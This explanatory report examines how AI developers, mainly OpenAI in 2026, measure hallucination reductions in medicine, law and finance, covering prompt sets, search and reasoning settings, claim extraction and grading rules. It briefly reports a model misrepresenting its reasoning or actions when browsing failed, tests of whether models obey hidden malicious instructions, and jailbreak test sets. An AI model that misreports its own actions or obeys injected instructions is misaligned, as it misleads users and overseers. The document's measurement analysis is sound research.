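# Measuring hallucination in deployed AI models in medicine, law and finance

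## What counts as a hallucination, and what companies have announced

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact even though it is false or the source the model relies on does not support it. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write an answer piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models, and people consult them about symptoms, leases and tax returns. Wrong answers to questions about medicine, law and finance can do serious harm, and OpenAI calls such questions "high stakes".

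During 2026 OpenAI released several new models for ChatGPT, along with figures for how much less they hallucinate in medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of a new default model, reported a 52.5% drop. The meaning of that figure depends on what OpenAI counted, because people use the word "hallucination" for several different things.

### Four kinds of hallucinated claim

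The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of the previous default model, contains an example. A user asks for the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason, and the older GPT‑5.2 Instant names Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which dates from the offseason before. The answer is false, though OpenAI describes it as "staler" than the new model's.

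A statement can also be unsupported by a document the user supplied. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease that sets no notice period and asks what the notice period is. The model replies, "sixty days, under your lease". Sixty days may well be the legal rule where the tenant lives, but the lease does not contain it.

Models also invent sources. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it turns up nothing. A real source that does not contain the claim is harder to catch. For example, a model might cite a real drug trial as proof that the drug prevents heart attacks, when the trial measured only cholesterol. The link works and the title fits, so the reader has to open the paper to find the error.

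These kinds call for different checks, and one medical answer can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, a patient might paste in a hospital discharge letter that prescribes ibuprofen, 400 mg three times a day, and ask for a summary in plain words. The summary gives the dose correctly but adds advice to take the tablets with food. A grader (the person or language model that decides whether a claim is true) who consults medical references will pass the summary because this advice is common, but a grader who compares it with the letter will fail it because the letter has nothing about food.

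Now suppose the letter contains a typing error and prescribes 10 grams of paracetamol a day, when the usual adult maximum is 4 grams. A summary that repeats the 10 grams is faithful to the letter but dangerous. The two graders swap verdicts, and both are correct by their own definitions.

OpenAI's tests seem closer to a check against real-world facts. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the grader is a language model with web access that looks for "factual errors" in the answers. The section on hallucinations does not define that term. A grader with a search engine should be able to catch a wrong date or a court case that never happened. OpenAI does not specify whether the grader opens each cited page to check that it supports the claim, or whether it counts a true addition to the user's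 own document as an error.

In another awkward case from the May announcement, a user submits a worked algebra problem and asks whether it looks okay. GPT‑5.5 Instant first calls the work correct. A few lines later, it finds that the solution does not satisfy the equation, identifies the user's mistake and solves the problem correctly. OpenAI prefers this to the older model's answer "because it recovers from its initial mistake", which seems fair. But a grader that checks each claim separately will find a false one in the first line, and the system card gives no rule for grading claims that the model later corrects in the same answer.

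### The product behind the name

In ChatGPT, OpenAI gives the model written instructions that the user does not see and connects it to web search. For some users, it also supplies past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. All of this can become part of the model's input, so the same model can be right in one setting and wrong in another. Search runs only when the model determines that it should, and OpenAI lists better choices about when to search among the improvements in GPT‑5.5 Instant.

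The model also changes, sometimes without a new name. On 5 May 2026, GPT‑5.5 Instant began to replace GPT‑5.3 Instant as the default for all ChatGPT users, though paying users could keep the old model for three months. ("Instant" marks a model that answers with little preliminary reasoning.) OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists a May update and a June update to GPT‑5.5 Instant, which kept its name. On a set of difficult prompts about graphic violence, the original gave an acceptable response 60.4% of the time and the June update 82.7%. That test doesn't measure factual accuracy, but it shows that a model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same.

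Since August, OpenAI has used the name "GPT‑5.6 Sol" for two models. ChatGPT's ordinary chat uses one version, while Work and Codex, the parts of OpenAI's product for office tasks and programming, use an earlier one from July. OpenAI's August figures on factual errors are for the chat version.

### Why models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explains hallucination statistically. It starts from a task that looks easier than writing answers, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used for this task, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. One accepts the answers to which the model gives a high probability and rejects the rest. If the model judges poorly, it must be giving a fair amount of probability to false answers, so it will sometimes write them.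 The paper proves that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of misjudgement, minus some correction terms. These terms are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

Some facts, such as birthdays in the paper's example, can't be inferred because no pattern connects them to anything else. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can learn a stranger's birthday only if the date appears in its training text, preferably more than once. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a standard statistical estimate of how much is missing altogether. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek‑V3, a Chinese model,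 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

By the same reasoning, we would expect models to make more errors about an obscure county court ruling than about the standard dose of a common drug, which the training text repeats thousands of times. False statements are still avoidable, because a model can always reply that it does not know. Later training could teach it to do so more often, but most tests give that reply no credit, so guessing can raise a model's score. Web search can supply the rare fact, but it also introduces a new source of error, because the model can misreport the page it finds.

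### The announcements of 2026

OpenAI published figures for sensitive domains in March, May and August, the last in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). All the figures come from the company's internal tests. The user-flagged set in the table contains conversations in which users reported a factual error in an earlier model's answer.

| New model | Test questions | What fell | Reduction | Compared with |
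|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.3 Instant (3 March) | Medicine, law, finance | "Hallucination rates" | 26.8% with web search, 19.7% without | "Prior models" |
| GPT‑5.3 Instant (3 March) | User-flagged set | "Hallucinations" | 22.5% with web search, 9.6% without | Not restated |
| GPT‑5.5 Instant (5 May) | Medicine, law, finance | "Hallucinated claims" | 52.5% | GPT‑5.3 Instant |
| GPT‑5.5 Instant (5 May) | User-flagged set | "Inaccurate claims" | 37.3% | GPT‑5.3 Instant |
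| GPT‑5.6 Luna (6 August) | Medicine, law, finance | Answers with at least one factual error | About 62% | GPT‑5.5 Instant |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol (6 August) | Medicine, law, finance | Answers with at least one factual error | 68% | GPT‑5.5 Instant |

The figures in the fourth column don't establish a steady acceleration, because, as the third column shows, they don't all measure the same thing. In March OpenAI did not state whether its rate counted claims or answers. In May it counted claims, and in August it counted answers. If an answer makes ten claims and gets one wrong, a count of claims includes one error in ten, but a count of answers treats the whole answer as an error. Multiplying the May and August figures together therefore can't show how much GPT‑5.6 Sol improved on GPT‑5.3 Instant.

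The baseline, the older model with which OpenAI compares the new one, is not always clear either. VentureBeat, a technology news site, took the "prior models" of March to mean the immediate predecessor, GPT‑5.2 Instant. That is plausible, but OpenAI used the plural and named no models. The August baseline is "GPT‑5.5 Instant", a name that by then covered three versions. OpenAI writes in a general note in the August card that comparison values come from the latest versions of earlier models. Yet the health-test scores for GPT‑5.5 Instant in the same card exactly match those from May, which suggests they come from the original release. It is unclear from the card which version the hallucination figures come from.

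Only the March announcement separates answers written with web search from answers written without it. It reports that the new model's rate of false claims was 26.8% lower than that of older models when both used search, and 19.7% lower when neither did. Neither figure measures how much search itself helps. VentureBeat wrote that the model "improves reliability by 19.7%" from internal knowledge, which confuses a cut in false claims with a rise in correct ones. If one claim in ten was false before, a 19.7% cut brings that to about 8 in 100, and the share of correct claims rises from 90% to 92%.

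In both March and May, the figure for medicine, law and finance is larger than the one for the user-flagged set. The system cards also describe a third set, made up of ordinary ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual content, which OpenAI calls its primary one. The May announcement gives no figure for this set, but the August card gives approximate figures for all three. GPT‑5.6 Luna, the model for free users, cut factual error rates by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts but by only about 30% on each of the other two sets. Someone who saw only the 62% in the announcement would expect about twice the improvement that OpenAI measured on its primary set. GPT‑5.6 Sol cut error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets.

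From September, the public wording became broader. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality, coding and professional work among the strengths that these cheaper models take from GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI called its most intelligent model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, which announced an upgrade a week later, again gives factuality its own heading. Hallucinations still have a section in two system cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update of those two models, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model called GPT‑6.1 Terra. Both cards also have a section on cases flagged by users.

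After the September upgrade, the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) that the model's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 60% to 54% on AA‑Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge. When the firm launched the test in 2025, it defined this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. A model can therefore lower its rate by admitting ignorance, and the 54% figure doesn't mean that more than half of what GPT‑6.1 Sol writes is false. Because the rate measures a different quantity from those in the table above, it doesn't belong in any of the table's columns.

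OpenAI's competitors make similar claims. VentureBeat noted in its March article that Anthropic had presented Claude Sonnet 4.6 as hallucinating less, but gave no number. It also mentioned that Google had to withdraw its Gemma 3 model after it produced false information about a lawmaker.

### From a conversation to a percentage

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. A question like this counts towards a published figure only if OpenAI chooses it for a test set. OpenAI then fixes the settings, such as whether the model can search the web and how long it can reason, and runs the question through both the new and baseline models.

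Next, each answer has to be split into separate claims, such as that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, that paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller, and that a particular guideline recommends it. The system cards do not describe how OpenAI does this. The grader then marks the claims it finds false. The claim error rate is the share of all checked claims that the grader marked false, and the answer error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such claim.

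The last step is to compare the models. In an invented example, the grader rejects 400 of 10,000 claims from the baseline model and 190 of 10,000 from the new one. The claim error rate falls from 4% to 1.9%, an absolute reduction of 2.1 percentage points. The relative reduction, which is the fall as a percentage of the old rate, is 52.5%. A fall from 40% to 19% would be the same relative reduction.

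## How the test questions and settings are chosen

A model's error rate depends on which questions it gets and on settings such as whether it can search the web and how long it can reason. OpenAI chooses the questions and settings before grading begins, so its choices affect the percentage it later announces.

### The three prompt sets

A prompt is the message, or the whole conversation so far, that a model has to answer. OpenAI tested GPT‑5.5 Instant on its high-stakes, user-flagged and factuality-heavy prompt sets. The factuality-heavy set, its primary one, is "representative of factuality-heavy ChatGPT production conversations", meaning conversations from real use of the product. OpenAI removed identifying details from the user-flagged conversations. The 52.5% in the May announcement comes from the high-stakes set, for which OpenAI chose difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.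 In its description, OpenAI does not say who wrote the high-stakes prompts or how many prompts each set contains.

None of these sets represents ordinary use. Even the factuality-heavy set leaves out the many conversations with few facts to get wrong, such as requests for a poem or a politer email. OpenAI writes in the card that it selected prompts to show where the model is "most likely to hallucinate", and it warns that the resulting values "do not reflect production prevalence". So if the card gave an error rate of 20% on the high-stakes set, that would not mean that one in five of ChatGPT's medical answers contains an error.

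### Why OpenAI tests on hard questions

Easy questions are a poor way to compare two good models. Suppose an old model errs on 2% of easy prompts and a new one on 1%. On a test of 500 prompts, that is 10 errors against 5, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about one time in four by luck. If the old model errs on 40% of hard prompts and the new one on 20%, a test of the same size gives 200 errors against 100, and a gap that large would almost never occur by luck. The new model halves the error rate in both cases, but 500 prompts are enough to establish this only on the hard test. This is what OpenAI means when it says its difficult sets provide a "sensitive research signal".

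Easy tests are also becoming less useful because recent models make so few errors on them. In December 2025 OpenAI tested GPT‑5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five subject areas when the model could browse the web. Measuring further improvement would take a very large test. Other kinds of test have the same problem. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped two tests of whether a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, because recent models got nearly perfect scores.

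Results on a hard test set are a poor guide to typical use. OpenAI offers a rough conversion for its gender bias test. It describes that test's prompts as about ten times more difficult than ordinary traffic, and it divides the score by ten to estimate bias in practice. It offers no such conversion for hallucinations.

The relative reduction may not carry over to ordinary use either. Training can fix a model's worst failures without reducing its occasional errors on simple questions, or do the reverse. The size of the improvement varies even among OpenAI's own sets of difficult questions, as GPT‑5.6 Luna's uneven results in August show.

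### Choosing questions the old model got wrong

If the questions in the user-flagged set come from an old model's failures, a new model can score higher than the old one on them without being better.

Suppose models A and B each err on 30% of all prompts. A errs on 10% of one half of the prompts and 50% of the other half. B's weak spots are the same size but unrelated to A's, so B errs on 30% of the prompts in each of A's halves. Users give A 1,000 prompts, split equally between the two halves, and A fails on 50 from its strong half and 250 from its weak half. The users flag all 300 failures, and the company turns them into a test set. Five-sixths of that set comes from A's weak half.

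Both models then answer the 300 prompts afresh. A doesn't fail on all of them again, because a language model's output is partly random. It fails on half of the 250 and a tenth of the 50, or 130 in total (43.3%). B fails on 90 (30%). The company could truthfully announce that B gives 31% fewer wrong answers on these prompts, even though the two models are equally good.

The result depends heavily on the details. If the company skipped the rerun and used A's original answers, A's error rate would be 100%, because the flagged prompts are the ones it got wrong, and B would appear to cut errors by 70%. If users had flagged B's failures instead of A's, A would look 31% better. If B had exactly the same weak spots as A, both models would err on 43.3% of the flagged prompts, and B's apparent improvement would disappear. A real successor probably has some but not all of the old model's weak spots,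 since the two share much of their training.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges a very similar effect in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. The test uses a fixed collection of jailbreaks that attacker models produced specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT‑5.5 Thinking and GPT‑5.6 Sol did worse than Astra, and OpenAI calls their lower scores "expected" given how the prompts were produced.

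This effect may inflate the 37.3% drop that OpenAI reported in May on the user-flagged set, depending mostly on which model's answers the users had flagged. OpenAI says only that they were users of "prior models". If most of the flags concerned GPT‑5.3 Instant, the baseline, the set is biased against it, as in the example. If they concerned older models, the bias is probably smaller, though GPT‑5.3 Instant may still share more weaknesses with those models than GPT‑5.5 Instant does. OpenAI already had a user-flagged set in March, on the day it released GPT‑5.3 Instant, so that set must have come mainly from flags on earlier models' answers. It is unclear whether OpenAI reused it in May or added newer conversations.

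Some other facts would help:

- Did OpenAI run the baseline afresh on the flagged conversations, or reuse old answers?
- Did anyone check that the statements users flagged were really false?
- Did OpenAI also use flagged conversations to train the new model?

The question about training matters because tests and training data sometimes overlap. In the December 2025 card, OpenAI disclosed that two of its tests for hidden malicious instructions came from the same data as the training material, and warned that they couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks as a result. OpenAI did not say in the card whether the hallucination sets have the same problem.

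The published figures suggest that the selection effect is modest. If it were large, we would expect a bigger drop on the user-flagged set than on the others. In March and May, the drop was smaller on the user-flagged set than on the high-stakes set, and in August GPT‑5.6 Luna improved about equally on the user-flagged and factuality-heavy sets. This evidence isn't conclusive, because flagged errors may be unusually hard to fix, which would mask the effect, and OpenAI may have used earlier failures to choose prompts for the other sets too.

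A fairer test would use equal numbers of failures from both models. In the example, each model would then err on about 36.7% of the prompts, and the result would correctly be a tie. Some people would have to use the new model before the test, but OpenAI already tries out new models on some users before release.

Even a balanced set would be biased, because users can flag only the errors they notice. A baseball fan will immediately spot a mistake about last year's signing, but a patient who reads wrongly that two drugs are safe together usually has no way of knowing. The user-flagged set therefore probably contains too few of the errors that matter most in medicine, law and finance.

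### Whether a model repeats a known error

In July, OpenAI began to report a more specific measure of errors in flagged conversations. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the answer error rate, along with a measure that counts only answers repeating the exact error the user had reported.

Suppose an older model told a tenant they had 30 days to appeal an eviction when they had only 10, and the tenant flagged the error. A new model gives the right deadline but sends the tenant to the wrong court. Its answer counts as an error on the first measure and a success on the measure of repeated errors.

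GPT‑5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT‑5.5 on these conversations, but it repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. So many of its answers seem to have avoided the flagged error but contained another one. The other error may be new, or the older answer may have contained several errors and the user reported only one.

The measure of repeated errors has two advantages. It covers mistakes that mattered enough for someone to report, and the grader only has to look for one known falsehood, which is easier than searching a long answer for anything that might be wrong. Programmers similarly keep a list of old bugs and check each release to make sure none has come back.

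But the selection effect is even stronger here. If model A makes the same mistake every time it fails on a given prompt, it repeats the flagged error 43.3% of the time when it answers the flagged prompts again. Model B fails on 30% of the prompts but makes different mistakes, so it repeats almost none of A's. The repeated-error rate therefore falls by nearly 100% from A to B, even though the two models are equally good. A drop in this rate can show that a company has removed particular errors, but it is weak evidence that the model is more reliable on questions nobody has flagged.

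The results for GPT‑6 Astra are more persuasive because both measures improved clearly. OpenAI reports that, on flagged conversations, Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT‑5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported errors. It adds that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production.

### What a combined figure can hide

OpenAI's announcements of March, May and August all combine medicine, law and finance. A combined figure can improve a great deal while one of the domains gets worse, as in this invented example:

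| Domain | Prompts | Old model's answers with an error | New model's answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 500 | 100 (20%) | 30 (6%) |
| Law | 300 | 60 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| Finance | 200 | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| All three | 1,000 | 180 (18%) | 90 (9%) |

The company could announce that errors in sensitive domains had halved, even though someone who used the model only for tax questions would get 50% more wrong answers than before.

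The combined figure also depends on the mix of prompts. If both models' error rates in the table stayed the same but the test used 300 medical prompts, 200 legal ones and 500 financial ones, the old model would give 150 answers with an error and the new one 113. The reduction would then be 25% instead of 50%.

OpenAI can separate results by domain, as it did in December 2025. It had a language model sort the prompts by subject and reported results for five areas, which included "financial and tax" and "legal and regulatory" but not medicine.

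Health performance slipped in GPT-5.3 Instant, even though OpenAI announced the 26.8% drop in the combined hallucination figure for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that it scored 54.1% on HealthBench, compared with 55.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. HealthBench tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations, and each answer is graded against criteria written for that conversation.

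These results are compatible because HealthBench rewards many things besides getting facts right, such as asking for missing information, so the lower score doesn't show that the model made more false medical claims. The 1.3-point drop is small, but the overall score combines much larger changes in different areas. On the criteria for handling possible emergencies, especially when to ask for more context before referring someone to care, the new model did 10.1% worse, which would matter far more to a person with chest pain than the average. Where the right answer depended on local healthcare and the location was unclear, its accuracy was 5.5% lower. It did 4.4% better at asking for important missing information and 4.0% better at expressing uncertainty that no further information could remove.

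HealthBench is public, so outsiders can read the conversations and run other models on them, but they can't do this with OpenAI's three hallucination sets. So they can't find out whether the legal prompts mostly concern American law, whether the medical ones resemble what patients ask, or how a competitor's model would do on the same questions. They also can't repeat the calculation with a different mix of domains.

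OpenAI has good reasons to keep test questions private. Two of the sets come from people's conversations, which may be sensitive even without names. Published questions also tend to end up in the training text of later models, which can then memorize the answers. OpenAI describes one of its biology tests as "uncontaminated" because it has never published the questions. For another test, it blocks certain websites when the model is allowed to browse. But OpenAI could still publish the number of prompts and the error rate in each domain without revealing any questions.

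### With and without web search

Access to search can change both a model's error rate and its apparent improvement over an earlier model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) compares GPT‑5.2 Thinking with GPT‑5.1 Thinking on real ChatGPT queries. With search, 93.9% of the newer model's answers were free of errors, compared with 91.2% of the older model's. Without search, the figures were 88.0% and 87.3%.

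With search, the share of answers containing an error fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, a relative reduction of 31%. Without search, it fell from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of less than 6%. OpenAI reported a 30% reduction in the main text of its announcement and gave the results without search only in an appendix table.

Turning on search nearly halved the new model's error rate, from 12.0% to 6.1%, a much bigger change than the upgrade produced with or without search. The results also suggest that most of the upgrade's benefit came from better use of search, and that the model's built-in knowledge improved only slightly. The March figures for GPT‑5.3 Instant show the same pattern, though the gap is smaller.

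The system card for GPT‑5.5 Instant mentions web access only for the grader. If OpenAI tested the model without search, the 52.5% was measured on a different setup from ChatGPT, which has search. If OpenAI tested it with search, the figure may not apply to products whose developers have left search out. The search setting could easily explain a large difference between the announced percentage and a given user's experience.

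Search can also fail. In a December 2025 test, OpenAI gave GPT‑5.2 Thinking questions that required browsing and made every browsing attempt return an error. The model misrepresented its reasoning or actions in 9.1% of cases, about the same as its predecessor's 9.4%. A hallucination test in which search always works would miss these cases.

### How long the model reasons

Many current models can work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI calls the amount of this work "reasoning effort". More effort generally gives better answers but takes longer and costs more.

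In December 2025 OpenAI ran its factuality test at the highest setting each model offered. That was a new level called "xhigh" for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, but only "high" for GPT‑5.1 Thinking, so part of the 31% reduction may come from letting the new model think for longer. The improvement was real for users who could get that extra effort, but the test doesn't show how the two models compare at equal effort.

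By August 2026 OpenAI had taken the opposite approach, running its safety tests for the update of GPT‑5.6 Sol and Luna at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because the vast majority of people use ChatGPT this way. The system card lists tests of disallowed content and mental health as examples. Its separate section on hallucinations doesn't repeat the setting, but presumably the same rule applied. Testing at the lowest setting is a better choice for a figure aimed at the general public.

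Improvements may also look largest at the lowest reasoning setting. On flagged conversations, GPT‑6 Astra's advantage over GPT‑5.6 Sol was "particularly pronounced" at very low reasoning settings, possibly because extra reasoning lets the older model catch some of the mistakes that the newer one avoids from the start. If so, a reduction measured at the lowest setting would overstate the benefit to someone who always uses a high one.

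Settings can affect a model's score even when its name stays the same. On HealthBench Professional, a version of the health test for clinicians' questions, GPT‑5.6 Luna scored 55.7 in the July card and 44.1 in the August card, with the same adjustment for answer length. The two releases of Luna are different versions and probably ran at different reasoning settings, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed to the gap.

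### Which setting a user gets

Developers can also build OpenAI's models into their own products through its programming interface (API). API users may get a different model, with different instructions, than ChatGPT users do. In December 2025, for example, GPT‑5.2 Instant had the API name "gpt‑5.2‑chat‑latest", while "gpt‑5.2" meant GPT‑5.2 Thinking. In May, GPT‑5.5 Instant became available as "chat‑latest". Judging by the name, the underlying model will change over time.

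The instructions can affect honesty as well as tone. In its own products, OpenAI adds standard instructions meant to stop a model from misleading users about its work. It left these out when it tested how often GPT‑6 Astra misled users in this way. An outside developer's product won't have that protection unless the developer writes similar instructions. OpenAI also cautions that the research environment it used to test GPT‑5.2 can give slightly different output from ChatGPT.

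The August update assigned models and settings by subscription. Free users and those on Go, a cheaper paid plan, got GPT‑5.6 Luna, with a Think button for harder questions. Plus and Pro users got GPT‑5.6 Sol with a slider. The slider ran from Instant through Medium, High and Extra High to Pro, according to the technology news site Android Authority. The table matches these users with OpenAI's August figures for medicine, law and finance, on the assumption that those figures come from the lowest reasoning setting.

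| Who is asking | Model from August 2026 | Reasoning effort | Closest published reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free or Go user | GPT‑5.6 Luna, August version | Lowest by default | About 62% |
| Free or Go user who taps Think | GPT‑5.6 Luna, August version | Higher | None |
| Plus or Pro user, slider at Instant | GPT‑5.6 Sol, August version | Lowest | 68% |
| Plus or Pro user, slider higher up | GPT‑5.6 Sol, August version | Chosen by the user | None |
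| User of Work or Codex | GPT‑5.6 Sol or Luna, July version | Depends on the task and the user's choice | None |
| User of another company's product | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer | None |

"None" doesn't mean that these users get worse answers. A Plus user who moves the slider to High before asking about ibuprofen and warfarin will probably get a more reliable answer than one who leaves it at Instant. But the announced 68% doesn't measure how much the new model has improved at High.

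## How answers are split into claims and each claim is judged

The same model answers can produce different error rates, depending on how a tester splits them into claims and judges each claim.

### One answer, step by step

Here is an invented reply to someone on warfarin who asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore back:

> Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises your risk of stomach bleeding, because ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and makes platelets less able to clump. Paracetamol is a better choice, and it doesn't affect warfarin. Please ring your clinic before you take anything.

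One claim here is false. Paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect if someone takes it regularly for a while.

The tester first picks out what can be checked. The last sentence is advice, so most methods drop it. "A better choice" is harder to classify because it sounds like an opinion, but a pharmacist would read it as a statement about risk, so we assume the tester keeps it here.

The next step is to split the answer into claims. The first sentence could be kept as one claim or split into four: the combination raises the risk of stomach bleeding, ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining, ibuprofen makes platelets less able to clump, and these two effects explain the extra risk. The second sentence contains two claims.

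Each claim then has to make sense on its own, because the grader will look it up separately. "It doesn't affect warfarin" has to include the word "paracetamol", and "paracetamol is a better choice" has to include "for someone who takes warfarin". Without the second phrase, the grader might find a trial in which ibuprofen relieved pain better than paracetamol and mark a true claim false.

Finally, the grader searches for evidence and gives a verdict. If it finds only a patient leaflet that calls paracetamol safe with warfarin, it may pass the false claim. If it finds the official product information, which warns about prolonged use, the grader will probably reject the claim.

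| How the tester handles the answer | Claims checked | Judged false | Claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per factual sentence | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Fine splitting | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Fine splitting, advice kept as a claim | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| Fine splitting, "for someone who takes warfarin" left out | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Fine splitting, only the leaflet found | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The answer error rate is less sensitive to these choices. The answer fails in the first four rows and passes only in the last.

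### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) laid out this procedure for long answers in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and other freelancers checked those facts against Wikipedia. A system's score was the share of its facts that Wikipedia supported, averaged over its biographies, with refusals excluded. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

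Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version in which a language model checks each fact against relevant Wikipedia passages. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human scores. These scores are averages, in which a false claim wrongly accepted cancels out a true one wrongly rejected, so individual verdicts were less reliable than the small gap suggests.

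Access to a source made a large difference. When ChatGPT judged the facts from memory, it wrongly ranked the older InstructGPT above PerplexityAI, scoring them 82.1% and 74.8%. Human graders gave them 42.5% and 71.5%.

The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but much less so in sensitive domains such as medicine, where guidelines conflict and a wrong dose would count the same as a wrong approval date. Min and colleagues warn against using the score for nuanced or debatable facts.

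SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes how it works. SAFE splits answers with an extended version of FActScore's instructions and rewrites each claim to stand alone. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the top three results and refines the query, using up to five queries in all. It then decides whether the results support the claim.

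For general topics, the choice between Google and Wikipedia may not matter much. *FactAlign* (2024) followed SAFE's procedure but searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's (1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was lower, at 0.82, for unsupported claims, which determine the error rate.

### How much the splitting matters

Metropolitansky and Larson ran four claim extractors on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same language model for each. VeriScore extracted 7,420 claims, their own Claimify 12,406, SAFE 22,786 and DnD 27,717.

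Part of the gap comes from deciding what counts as a claim. Human annotators found factual claims in 63% of the sentences. SAFE and DnD extracted supposed claims from over 90% of the remaining sentences, which inflates the total with material that has little to do with factual accuracy. VeriScore skipped about a third of the sentences that did contain a factual claim, so any errors in them went unchecked. The decision is also hard for people. The annotators' agreement began at 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.72 only after they had practised and discussed their disagreements.

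Claimify selects the checkable content, resolves ambiguity and then splits what remains into claims. If readers probably wouldn't agree on what a sentence means, Claimify drops the whole sentence. This keeps an answer from being marked wrong because of a misreading, but it also means vague answers can go unchecked. For example, graders would never see "Don't combine it with the other one", even though it could be dangerous advice about two drugs.

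Metropolitansky and Larson also measured the effect of missing context. They wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible and ran both versions through a Google-based check. The verdicts conflicted for 11.5% to 13% of claims, depending on the extractor. For a model that gets a few per cent of its claims wrong, such conflicts could easily outnumber the real errors.

Using the same extractor for both models cancels out some of this in the comparison, but not all of it if the newer model writes differently, for example by packing more reasons into each sentence. OpenAI has not described its extractor, so outsiders can't estimate how much remains.

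### What the grader counts as an error

OpenAI describes its web-connected grader in the same words in the system cards of December 2025, May 2026 and August 2026, but it doesn't name the model or publish the grader's instructions. In December, OpenAI counted an answer as wrong only if it contained a "major" factual error, a term it didn't define. In May and August, it counted an answer as wrong if it contained any factual error, which would raise the answer error rate of an unchanged model. The August card warns, in its section on disallowed content, that graders and datasets change over time and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable.

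Other researchers do publish their instructions. The grader in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) compares claims with a summary written by the patient's clinician and labels each claim supported, contradicted or not addressed. It must ignore its own medical knowledge, so a plausible claim that the summary doesn't mention counts as not addressed. The grader also compares how certain the claim and the summary are. A claim that the patient has pneumonia is contradicted if the summary only raises it as a possibility, and a claim that the patient may have pneumonia is contradicted if the summary states the diagnosis outright.

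The choice to count partial support can matter even more. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether the quotations that models cite support the models' clinical claims. With GPT‑5 mini as the grader, 32.9% of GPT‑4.1 mini's cited claims had full support, but 94.7% had at least partial support.

The rule on partial support can determine which of two models scores higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 had full support for 44.1% of its claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for only 35.9%. When partial support also counted, Haiku scored 88.2% and Sonnet 99.0%. A company that switched from Haiku to Sonnet could therefore truthfully report that unsupported claims had fallen by more than 90% or risen by 15%, depending on whether it counted partial support.

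### Claims with no settled verdict

Competent graders can disagree about whether a claim is correct, for example when trials conflict or two medical societies recommend different things. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, point out that checking a claim against its cited source doesn't solve this, because the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They use a third label, "inconclusive", and apply it to a whole sentence if any part is inconclusive and no part is contradicted.

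Laws vary by place. Landlords have 21 days to return a tenant's deposit in California and 14 in New York. If a user doesn't say where they live and the model answers "21 days", a grader that happens to open a page about California law will mark the claim correct. The model's mistake is presenting one state's rule as universal, which a grader can easily miss when it checks each claim in isolation.

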